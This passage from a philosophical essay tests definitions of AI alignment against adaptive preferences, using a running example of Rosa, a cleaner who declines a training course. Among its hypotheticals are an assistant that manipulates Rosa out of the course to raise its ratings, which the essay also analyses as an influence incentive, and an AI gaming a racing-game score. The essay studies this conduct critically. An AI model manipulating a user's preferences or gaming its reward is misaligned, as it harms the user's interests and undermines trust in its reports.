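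The size of AI companies makes this worse. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month. Suppose a million people in low-paid jobs turn down training, 100,000 of them because they have adapted, and an assistant classifies 80 per cent of each group correctly. It would rightly doubt 80,000 people and wrongly doubt 180,000, so nearly seven in ten of the people it doubted would not have adapted. Eighty per cent is also a generous assumption, since the tests for deformed preferences need facts about a person's past that an assistant seldom has. A prejudiced careers adviser misjudges only the people who come to one office, and they can try another, whereas everyone who used the same assistant would be exposed to the same mistake.

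Nussbaum answers the charge of paternalism by protecting people's opportunities and letting them decide whether to use them. An assistant that follows her doesn't have to decide whose preferences are adaptive. It can ask the hotel to open the course to all its cleaners, then accept any cleaner's refusal at face value.

This answers most of the charge, but it can waste scarce resources. Suppose again that an assistant shares out 12 hours of a careers adviser's time between Rosa and Ana. If it aims to give them equal opportunities, it offers each of them six hours, however keen they seem. If Rosa doesn't want hers, they go to waste, even though Ana could have used them. The assistant could hold Rosa's hours for a month and then offer Ana any that are left. That would waste less and still give Rosa a real chance, but somebody would have to decide how long she should have to take up the offer.

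An assistant also can't avoid influencing people when it makes offers, because it has to choose which opportunities to mention and how often. This was Rosa's complaint.

London and Heidari accept that overriding somebody's choice is occasionally right. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Alan Goldman, a man deep in conversation steps onto a downtown train although he wants to go uptown, and his friend pulls him off. They think such an action needs four conditions:

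1. The helper knows what the person would choose by his own considered values.
2. The person is missing a fact that would change his choice.
3. There is no chance to tell him.
4. The interference costs him less than the mistake would.

An assistant that deals with Rosa through messages can rarely meet the third condition, because it can tell her whatever she is missing. It usually can't meet the first either. London and Heidari do allow software that restricts people at their own request, such as a program that stops them sending messages when they are drunk.

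### Deliberating with the person

Telling Rosa a fact won't help if no missing fact explains her refusal. For such cases Serene Khader proposes deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it relies on an idea of human flourishing, but people from different cultures are supposed to work out that idea together and keep it modest and vague enough for most of them to accept. A development worker who suspects that a woman's preference is adaptive takes this as a reason to talk to her. The conversation may show that nothing is wrong with the preference. If it does seem bad for her, the woman helps decide what, if anything, should change, and the worker doesn't force her.

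Khader's method answers the charge of testimonial injustice better than any attempt to classify people from a distance, because what the woman says can change the helper's mind. It is less clear that an AI could follow the method. An assistant could hold a million such conversations, but if nothing the women said could change its idea of flourishing, it would only be persuading them, and AI systems already persuade people better than human experts do. Developers who wanted real deliberation would have to let users' objections change the assistant's standards. A chatbot on Rosa's phone may also be unable to lobby the hotel or introduce her to other women who took the course, as a development worker can.

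Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to support human flourishing more directly. They think alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as psychology long concentrated on mental illness, and they call for "positive alignment" as well. A system that aims at a user's long-term good, they suggest, would be less likely to flatter her. They recognise the danger of paternalism, and distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorises a system to help her live up to her own higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", where somebody else sets those goals. Under their proposal, users who want a system that just follows instructions could have one.

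Consent does little to help the Rosa who gave up, because she would probably choose the system that leaves her alone. Filters that rely on a person's wishes about her own preferences do little for her either. Measuring flourishing is also difficult, because life satisfaction is usually one of its components, and Sen's objection to contentment as a measure of welfare applies to life satisfaction too.

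Laukkonen and colleagues also want many institutions and communities, rather than a single company, to decide what AI systems should promote. This would prevent one developer's idea of a good life from reaching a billion people. But if Helen's elders could adapt the assistant for everybody in their community, they might remove the information that a woman born there would need in order to leave. London and Heidari's division of authority helps here, because communities and users could shape the assistant's advice about how to live, but nobody could adjust the part that protects the basic minimums.

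### What to say to Rosa

Rosa has asked the assistant to stop mentioning the course, and it can't tell which history led her to ask. It could reply that it has stopped, that she can still join until the end of the month, and that it will give her the details if she asks. It could also mention similar courses unconnected to the hotel and ask whether any change would make one suit her. She doesn't have to answer, and the assistant shouldn't ask again.

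Even a preferentist could justify asking once. In the earlier example, the Rosa with the vindictive employer would gain 6 points from a course that her employer couldn't punish her for. Suppose 15 per cent of the women who refuse are in her position, asking leads a third of them to a safe course, and the annoyance of being asked takes 0.2 points from everybody. The average gain is 0.15 × ⅓ × 6 = 0.3 points, which outweighs the annoyance. By the second time, most of those willing to answer will have done so. If asking again would help only a tenth of the women in her position, the gain falls to 0.09 points, and the assistant should not ask.

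The same reply does something different in each history.

- The Rosa who thought it over reads a few lines and hears no more about it. The assistant hasn't suggested that she doesn't know her own mind.
- The Rosa with the vindictive employer learns that she has options outside the hotel. She may be afraid to explain, especially if the hotel supplied the assistant, so the reply shouldn't ask about her employer and should tell her who can read her answer. London and Heidari describe a similar risk with monitoring devices that relatives buy for an older person, which may serve the relatives' wish for safety over the older person's wish for privacy.
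- The Rosa whom an assistant talked out of the course is owed a correction. If it was the same assistant, it may have a record of what it told her. It should say once, and plainly, that it discouraged her and which of its claims were wrong. This is the only history that the assistant could discover without asking her anything. If it was a different assistant, she gets the ordinary reply.
- The Rosa who gave up will probably ignore the question. The assistant should still stop, since it has no better claim than she does to know what would be good for her now. But it should not remove her from the list of people whom the hotel invites next year, because she never asked to lose her place.

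Further messages from the assistant can't do much more for the Rosa who gave up. Seeing a colleague take the course and come back with a better job might do for her what the SEWA videos did for their viewers. The assistant could help by trying to get the hotel to accept that colleague.

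## Which definitions of alignment does the objection defeat?

An assistant that stops the reminders when Rosa asks has followed her instruction, but whether it is aligned depends on the definition, and researchers use several. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a paper from Anthropic, leaves open whether an aligned AI should go by people's preferences, their idealised preferences, their well-being or an ethical ranking of outcomes. It adds that developers may have to make training choices that implicitly favour one of these.

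Gabriel separates six possible targets: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A later review, *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), presents six such goals as the prevailing ones. Two of the four Rosas test these definitions best. One gave up on the course after years of refusals. The other lost interest because she was talked out of it by the assistant, which now obeys her request for silence.

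### Obeying instructions and intentions

An AI aligned with instructions does "what I instruct it to do". Gabriel worries that such an AI could take instructions too literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did. An AI that learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners circled, collecting points, and never finished the race. An AI aligned with expressed intentions does "what I intend it to do", so it has to understand what people mean. Rosa's request leaves little room for misunderstanding, so on both definitions the assistant that stops its reminders is aligned, whether she gave up on the course or the assistant talked her out of it.

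This verdict doesn't seem to be a fault in the version where Rosa gave up. Her instruction is about reminders. A developer who calls the assistant aligned because it obeyed her isn't claiming that silence is good for her, or that the hotel may give her place away. Sen objected to using satisfied desires to measure how well off people are, and a definition based on obedience doesn't measure that.

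When the assistant has talked Rosa out of the course, the verdict is a fault, because the assistant helped produce the instruction it now follows. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that an instruction-following system can also have an influence incentive. If it adds up its score across all the instructions it receives, it gains by persuading Rosa to ask for easier things. They suggest building systems that aim to carry out each instruction well but have no preference about which instructions they receive. Such a system would gain nothing by persuading Rosa, though it is still unclear how to build one at scale.

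### Trying to do what she wants

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines alignment by the AI's motives. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he called a system "intent aligned" if it is "trying to do what you want it to do". An assistant that buys apples for somebody who prefers oranges is aligned on this definition if it buys them because it thinks she would like them. Knowing her tastes better would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what she wants, and would weigh how important a question is against how much asking it would annoy her.

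On Christiano's definition, an assistant that obeys Rosa after she has given up is aligned if it is trying to do what she wants. That could mean what she now says she wants, or what she would have wanted if the hotel had accepted her. Christiano grants that "what you want" is hard to make precise, and by "want" he means some idealisation rather than a passing wish. His definition therefore clearly settles whether the assistant is aligned only if somebody adds a theory of wanting, and that theory could be any of those the objection is directed at.

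This definition does better in the case where the assistant talked Rosa out of the course. If the assistant discouraged her to raise its ratings, it was not trying to do what she wanted, so it was misaligned then even though it obeys her now. If it sincerely thought she would want a frank warning, it was aligned but mistaken. We can't tell from the assistant's training which of these happened. Christiano points out that evolution selected human beings for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to conclude that people are trying to maximise it. We would need evidence of the assistant's motives at the time, which its present obedience doesn't provide.

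The definition also deliberately excludes accidents. If a well-meaning assistant slowly wears down Rosa's ambition without noticing, it has made a mistake about her psychology, which Christiano does not count as misalignment. This is a reasonable way to divide up research, but anyone who cares about what happens to Rosa needs another term for that kind of failure.

### Preferences, revealed or informed

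An AI aligned with revealed preferences does "what my behaviour reveals I prefer". This definition counts the AI as aligned with both Rosas when it keeps quiet. Here that is a fault in the definition in both cases, because revealed preferences cover many more matters than an instruction does. The AI uses Rosa's refusals to decide things she has never mentioned, such as how many hours of a careers adviser's time to give her. Gabriel sees no clear reason why revealed preferences should have authority over what an AI does. He thinks satisfying them is at most a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy.

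Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a similar argument, citing Sen and Nussbaum on how preferences adapt to what is available and on the trouble with equating a person's best interests with her preferences. They object to using preferences as the target for an assistant that helps with a person's whole life over many years. They leave room for fitting reward functions to choices in narrower tasks. When someone buys groceries or plans a trip, she can usually weigh price against quality, and a system that learns how she does so can do little damage if it stays within that task.

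Gabriel describes informed preferences as what I would want "if I were rational and informed". This definition may condemn the assistant that talked Rosa out of the course, since she might want the course again if she learned what the assistant did. It helps less with the Rosa who gave up, who could learn every fact and still be indifferent, as the section on filters for bad preferences showed. The general reason, which Gabriel takes from the philosopher David Hume, is that someone can have full information, choose her means perfectly and still pursue any end, including one that harms her. Some philosophers reply that ends can be irrational too, such as devoting a life to counting blades of grass. Gabriel doesn't build on this reply because philosophers disagree about which ends it would rule out. Leaving the indifference of the Rosa who gave up uncorrected is a worse fault in this definition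 than in the one based on instructions, because informed preferences were meant to correct preferences that misrepresent a person.

### Interests and values

An AI aligned with interests does "what is in my interest, or what is best for me, objectively speaking". Gabriel has in mind goods such as health, security, education, relationships and a sense of self-worth, and cites Sen and Nussbaum's work on capabilities. Adaptation doesn't change these interests, because a woman who has stopped asking for food still needs it.

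The problem is that Rosa's own decision counts only to the extent that autonomy is one good among others. Suppose the course leads to a badly paid job far from her grandchildren. An assistant that flattered her out of it may then count as aligned, because she ended up better off. If instead the course would be good for her but she has given up on it, an assistant that respects her refusal may count as misaligned. A capability-based assistant avoids this by protecting the opportunity and letting her decline it. Gabriel makes a different objection, that an act can serve someone's interests and still be wrong. For example, stealing might be good for the thief, and a society might benefit from punishing an innocent person.

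He therefore prefers values as the target, which he defines as the agent doing "what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society". Moral principles can combine several of the other targets. For example, Mill's harm principle lets people act as they wish unless they harm others, and an AI could follow a person's directions within similar limits. If those limits include a ban on manipulation, the assistant that talked Rosa out of the course is misaligned, even if it did her some good.

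The words "as defined by the individual or society" expose the definition to the objection again, because moral beliefs can be adaptive too. The woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat thinks that this is right, and so do her neighbours. Gabriel wants a fair process for choosing principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than having developers pick one person's or one society's morality and load it into a machine. Whether an assistant that helps her serve everyone else first counts as aligned then depends on that process.

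Of the 94 alignment papers that Smart and colleagues read, 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, 91 per cent did not identify whose values the AI should follow, and 87 per cent relied on utility maximisation. Most of these papers treat preferences as a stand-in for values, so the objection to preferences applies to them too.

### The norms of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow the norms appropriate to its role. They think developers already do this but describe it incorrectly. When companies train a chatbot on human feedback, they ask raters which of two answers follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful. A rater who picks one is judging how good it is as an answer of that kind, and may not want to receive it. The ratings are evidence of a standard that the chatbot learns to meet.

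For a general assistant, the standard would be an ideal of good assistance. On their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows what the person prefers. When a choice is hard, it helps her make a better-informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. It puts her values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and it lets those values change without manipulating or restricting them. It also refuses to harm other people on her behalf.

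By this standard, the assistant that talked Rosa out of the course is misaligned. An assistant helping the Rosa who gave up is aligned if it stops the reminders, draws no conclusion about what is good for her and leaves the course open in case she changes her mind. Both verdicts seem right, partly because the standard requires little for the Rosa who gave up. An assistant could meet it and still leave her in the situation the hotel created.

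### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran make the effect of AI on people's preferences the main subject of alignment. They describe preferences as layered, starting with momentary wants, then practical goals, then a person's sense of who she is, and finally her broadest values. They also hold that whatever she interacts with partly shapes these preferences. Since an AI can't avoid affecting them, Kanwal and Tran ask which effects are acceptable. Their system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, which includes flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, but only within five limits on how it may change her.

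One of the limits caps the total amount of influence. The designers choose a baseline, such as how Rosa's preferences would develop without the AI, and measure how far she has moved from it at each step. The sum of these distances must stay below a budget. Suppose Rosa values the course 6 points more than staying in her job, and the assistant lowers this gap by 1 point a week. The distance is 1 in the first week, 2 in the second and so on, so the total reaches 15 in the fifth week and 21 in the sixth. Whoever sets the budget decides whether the assistant may change her mind. A budget of 20 would stop it just before she ceased to prefer the course. A budget of 30 would let it continue, because the total is only 28 in the seventh week, by which time she would rather stay in her job.

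The other limits catch some of what the budget misses.

- Factual errors that shape a person's preferences must not grow. An assistant that exaggerated how few jobs the course leads to would break this limit, though one that flattered her without misinforming her might not.
- She must not regret the outcome when she judges it at the end. This does nothing for the Rosa whom the assistant talked out of the course, since she is content.
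- The layers of her preferences must not conflict too much. This limit could even favour adaptation, because a woman torn between an ambition and a job she can't leave becomes more coherent once she drops the ambition.
- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open, which is a reason to leave her on the hotel's list.

An assistant that keeps quiet has no influence on the Rosa who gave up, so it counts as aligned. One that revived her interest by 1 point a week would use up the budget as fast as one that lowered it at the same rate, because the measure ignores the direction of a change. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm such as discrimination, and they write that AI may sometimes have to intervene to protect a person's agency. They also allow other baselines, such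 as a human tutor for an educational system. If the baseline for Rosa were a conscientious careers adviser, an assistant that kept quiet would depart from it. But to choose that baseline, designers would first have to decide what the hotel's cleaners are owed.

### The verdicts compared

In each row, the assistant has stopped the reminders as Rosa asked.

| An aligned AI… | The Rosa who gave up | The Rosa whom it talked out of the course | Is the verdict a fault? |
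|---|---|---|---|
| follows instructions or intentions | Aligned | Aligned | Yes for the Rosa it talked out of the course, since it helped to produce her instruction |
| tries to do what she wants (Christiano) | Aligned, unless "want" means something more than her present wish | Misaligned earlier if it was after ratings, aligned now | Only if someone judges it by the present alone |
| satisfies revealed preferences | Aligned | Aligned | Yes for both |
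| satisfies informed preferences | Aligned if the facts would not revive her interest | Misaligned only if the facts would undo the persuasion | Yes wherever facts make no difference |
| serves her interests | Depends on whether the course is good for her | Depends on whether the course was good for her | Yes, since her own decision counts for too little |
| follows moral values | Depends on whose values | Misaligned if the values forbid manipulation | Yes if the values have adapted too |
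| meets the norms of a good assistant | Aligned if it leaves the course open to her | Misaligned | No, if the norms are sound |
| keeps its influence within limits | Aligned | Misaligned if it exceeded a limit | Partly, since the limits also restrict help |

Adaptation and manipulation defeat different definitions of alignment. Adaptation is a problem for a definition that treats what Rosa wants as a guide to what would benefit her, but not for one that requires only that the AI obey her. Manipulation is a problem for any definition that requires only that the AI's behaviour fit her current wishes, because the AI can satisfy it by changing those wishes.

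### Is alignment only a relation?

A defender of preference-based definitions can say that they were never meant to guarantee a good outcome. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, point out that alignment is a relation, so anybody who uses the word has to say what is aligned and with what. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives the example of an AI that is aligned with somebody who wants to deceive other people, even though it harms the people it deceives. On this view, the assistant that obeys the Rosa who gave up is aligned with Rosa. If she misses out on a better job because of her indifference, that is bad luck or injustice, but the assistant is still aligned with her.

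Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, supports part of this defence by arguing that harm alone can't show misalignment, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time, and Großmann thinks people should judge AI the same way. He imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in the year 2000. Its developers could reasonably have called it aligned. If transformers did severe harm decades later, anyone who judged by results would have to change that verdict, and there is no obvious date after which the verdict would be final.

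This is a sound point about the word, but if alignment is only a fit between a system and a person's preferences, the fact that a system is aligned gives no reason to think that it benefits her. Russell can't defend his first principle this way, because he offers his principles as an account of beneficial machines. Buyers may also take the word to mean more than this defence allows. According to Smart and colleagues, the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives because the company claimed that its training method is value-aligned.

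The defence also fails for the assistant that talked Rosa out of the course. Großmann uses "performative target shift" for cases where a system's actions change the preferences by which people later judge it. He wants the target fixed in advance, which would make this assistant misaligned, since Rosa wanted the course when she started using it. But a system that optimises someone's initial preferences can hold her to wishes she has outgrown. So the relation must specify when a person's preferences count as well as whose preferences count, and the idea of a relation doesn't settle when.

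The defence also leaves open who the other party is. Suppose the hotel supplies the assistant and would rather its cleaners didn't apply for training. An assistant that discourages Rosa is then aligned with the hotel. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, start from cases like this, in which an AI does exactly what its operator intends and other people suffer because the operator's goals conflict with theirs. They conclude that aligning AI systems alone isn't enough to secure good results, and that the institutions around those systems need aligning too.

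Jha and colleagues show that different definitions of alignment can give very different verdicts. Some researchers call an AI aligned if it reliably does what its users or developers want, and by that definition the silent assistant is aligned. Others call an AI misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, make undesirable social trends worse. By that definition, silence towards one cleaner hardly matters, but an assistant that dropped every reluctant cleaner in a hotel chain from the training lists could be misaligned even though it obeyed each of them. Jha and colleagues therefore ask researchers to use more specific terms and to be open about the different things that "alignment" means.

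### When the norms come from the same society

The definitions that do best in the table rely on norms, agreements or lists of goods, which also come from people who live under unequal power. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive and shape people's preferences against their own interests. In a society that looks down on cleaners, most raters might agree that a good assistant doesn't encourage a cleaner to aim higher. Similarly, chatbots giving job advice recommended benefits to men that American adults thought suited breadwinners, and benefits to women that they thought suited caregivers.

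One reply concerns who does the judging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice some form of discrimination, an AI that learns from everybody's ratings equally will cause harm. They suggest giving more weight to the people most exposed to the harm, who also tend to know more about it, or even letting the person with the strongest objection decide. The people most exposed may be the ones who have given up, but it takes only one who hasn't. Suppose ten cleaners vote on a rule that would drop women from the training list after a single refusal, and one objection blocks it. If each cleaner independently has a 60 per cent chance of having given up, the chance that nobody objects is

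0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6 per cent. A group is therefore much safer than one woman's preferences, as long as its members' histories are independent. They often aren't, because the same hotel refused all ten. The women near Mahabubnagar apparently felt no anger about their water supply, so a veto would have done them no good before the government programme. It would help to include people whose circumstances have since improved. A former cleaner who once gave up and later trained can compare the two outlooks, as Vasanti could when she began helping other battered women.

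Another reply is to set conditions on the agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow standards negotiated by everyone affected, but a woman who expects little will settle for little, as Sen observed of families. They therefore consider requiring that the parties start from a fair bargaining position, or that the standards be ones nobody could reasonably reject, an idea from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon's test helps, because the woman who goes hungry could reasonably reject the rule that wives eat last even though she accepts it. But it helps only if her claim to food counts as much as her husband's, which her neighbours deny. Großmann finds proposals to align AI with the results of a fair process more plausible than a search for the one correct set of values, but he makes the related complaint that they replace the problem of finding the right values with that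 of defining fairness.

Lists of goods such as Nussbaum's have a different advantage, because adaptation mostly leads people to leave goods out. If people who have long gone without food and schooling still say these matter, their agreement is better evidence than that of people who never lacked them. Gabriel reports that capability measures have won some support across cultures. But oppression can also lead people to count something like obedience to husbands as a good, so a list needs an argument for what it includes, beyond agreement.

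Edelman and colleagues try to build the argument into the way an AI represents values. They object that a preference ranking looks the same whether a person puts her career first out of ambition or under social pressure. Written principles have a different weakness, since an AI that has only the words "be helpful" can't tell whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which restrict what may count as a value or norm without dictating which ones people should hold. The belief that a good wife eats last is a hard test for the four kinds of restriction they describe.

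- A value must be part of living well, and not just a means to something else. The belief passes, because the woman sees being a good wife as part of a good life.
- A norm must have roots in something a community practises or accepts. The belief passes again.
- A norm must do the job that norms exist for, which on some theories means that people can justify it to one another. The belief probably fails, provided the wives are among those who need convincing.
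- A new value must improve on an older one, for instance by correcting something it left out. The belief may lose to the value of caring for the whole family, including oneself, and the woman could recognise this as an improvement by her own lights.

The most neutral restrictions therefore fail to exclude the oppressive norm, and those that do exclude it depend on the assumption that her judgement and her claims count. Edelman and colleagues accept that a model has to be based on some view of what values are. They also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

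One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a chatbot interviews people about how an AI should handle difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, such as whether the words are kind, instead of recording slogans like "pro-life" or "pro-choice". Such an interview might help the Rosa who gave up. She could say that at work she cares about her colleagues' respect and time with her grandchildren, and that she avoids applying for things because refusals hurt. The method leaves out criteria that only serve some further purpose, so her colleagues' respect would count as a value and her avoidance would not. An assistant could then tell her, if she asked, whether the course would serve what she cares about. This would help only if she still cared about something the course could give her.

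Norms can have the same bad origins as preferences, but people can respond differently when they discover this. If Rosa's good consists in what she now prefers, it makes no difference that the refusals produced the preference. But if people who look down on cleaners wrote the rules for the hotel's assistant, that is a reason to re-examine the rules, because a norm is supposed to have a justification and the justification for these may be poor. People who hold that whatever the stakeholders agree on is right because they agreed on it can't give this reply. They give agreement the final authority that preferentists give to preferences, so Elster's question about the fox applies to agreement too.
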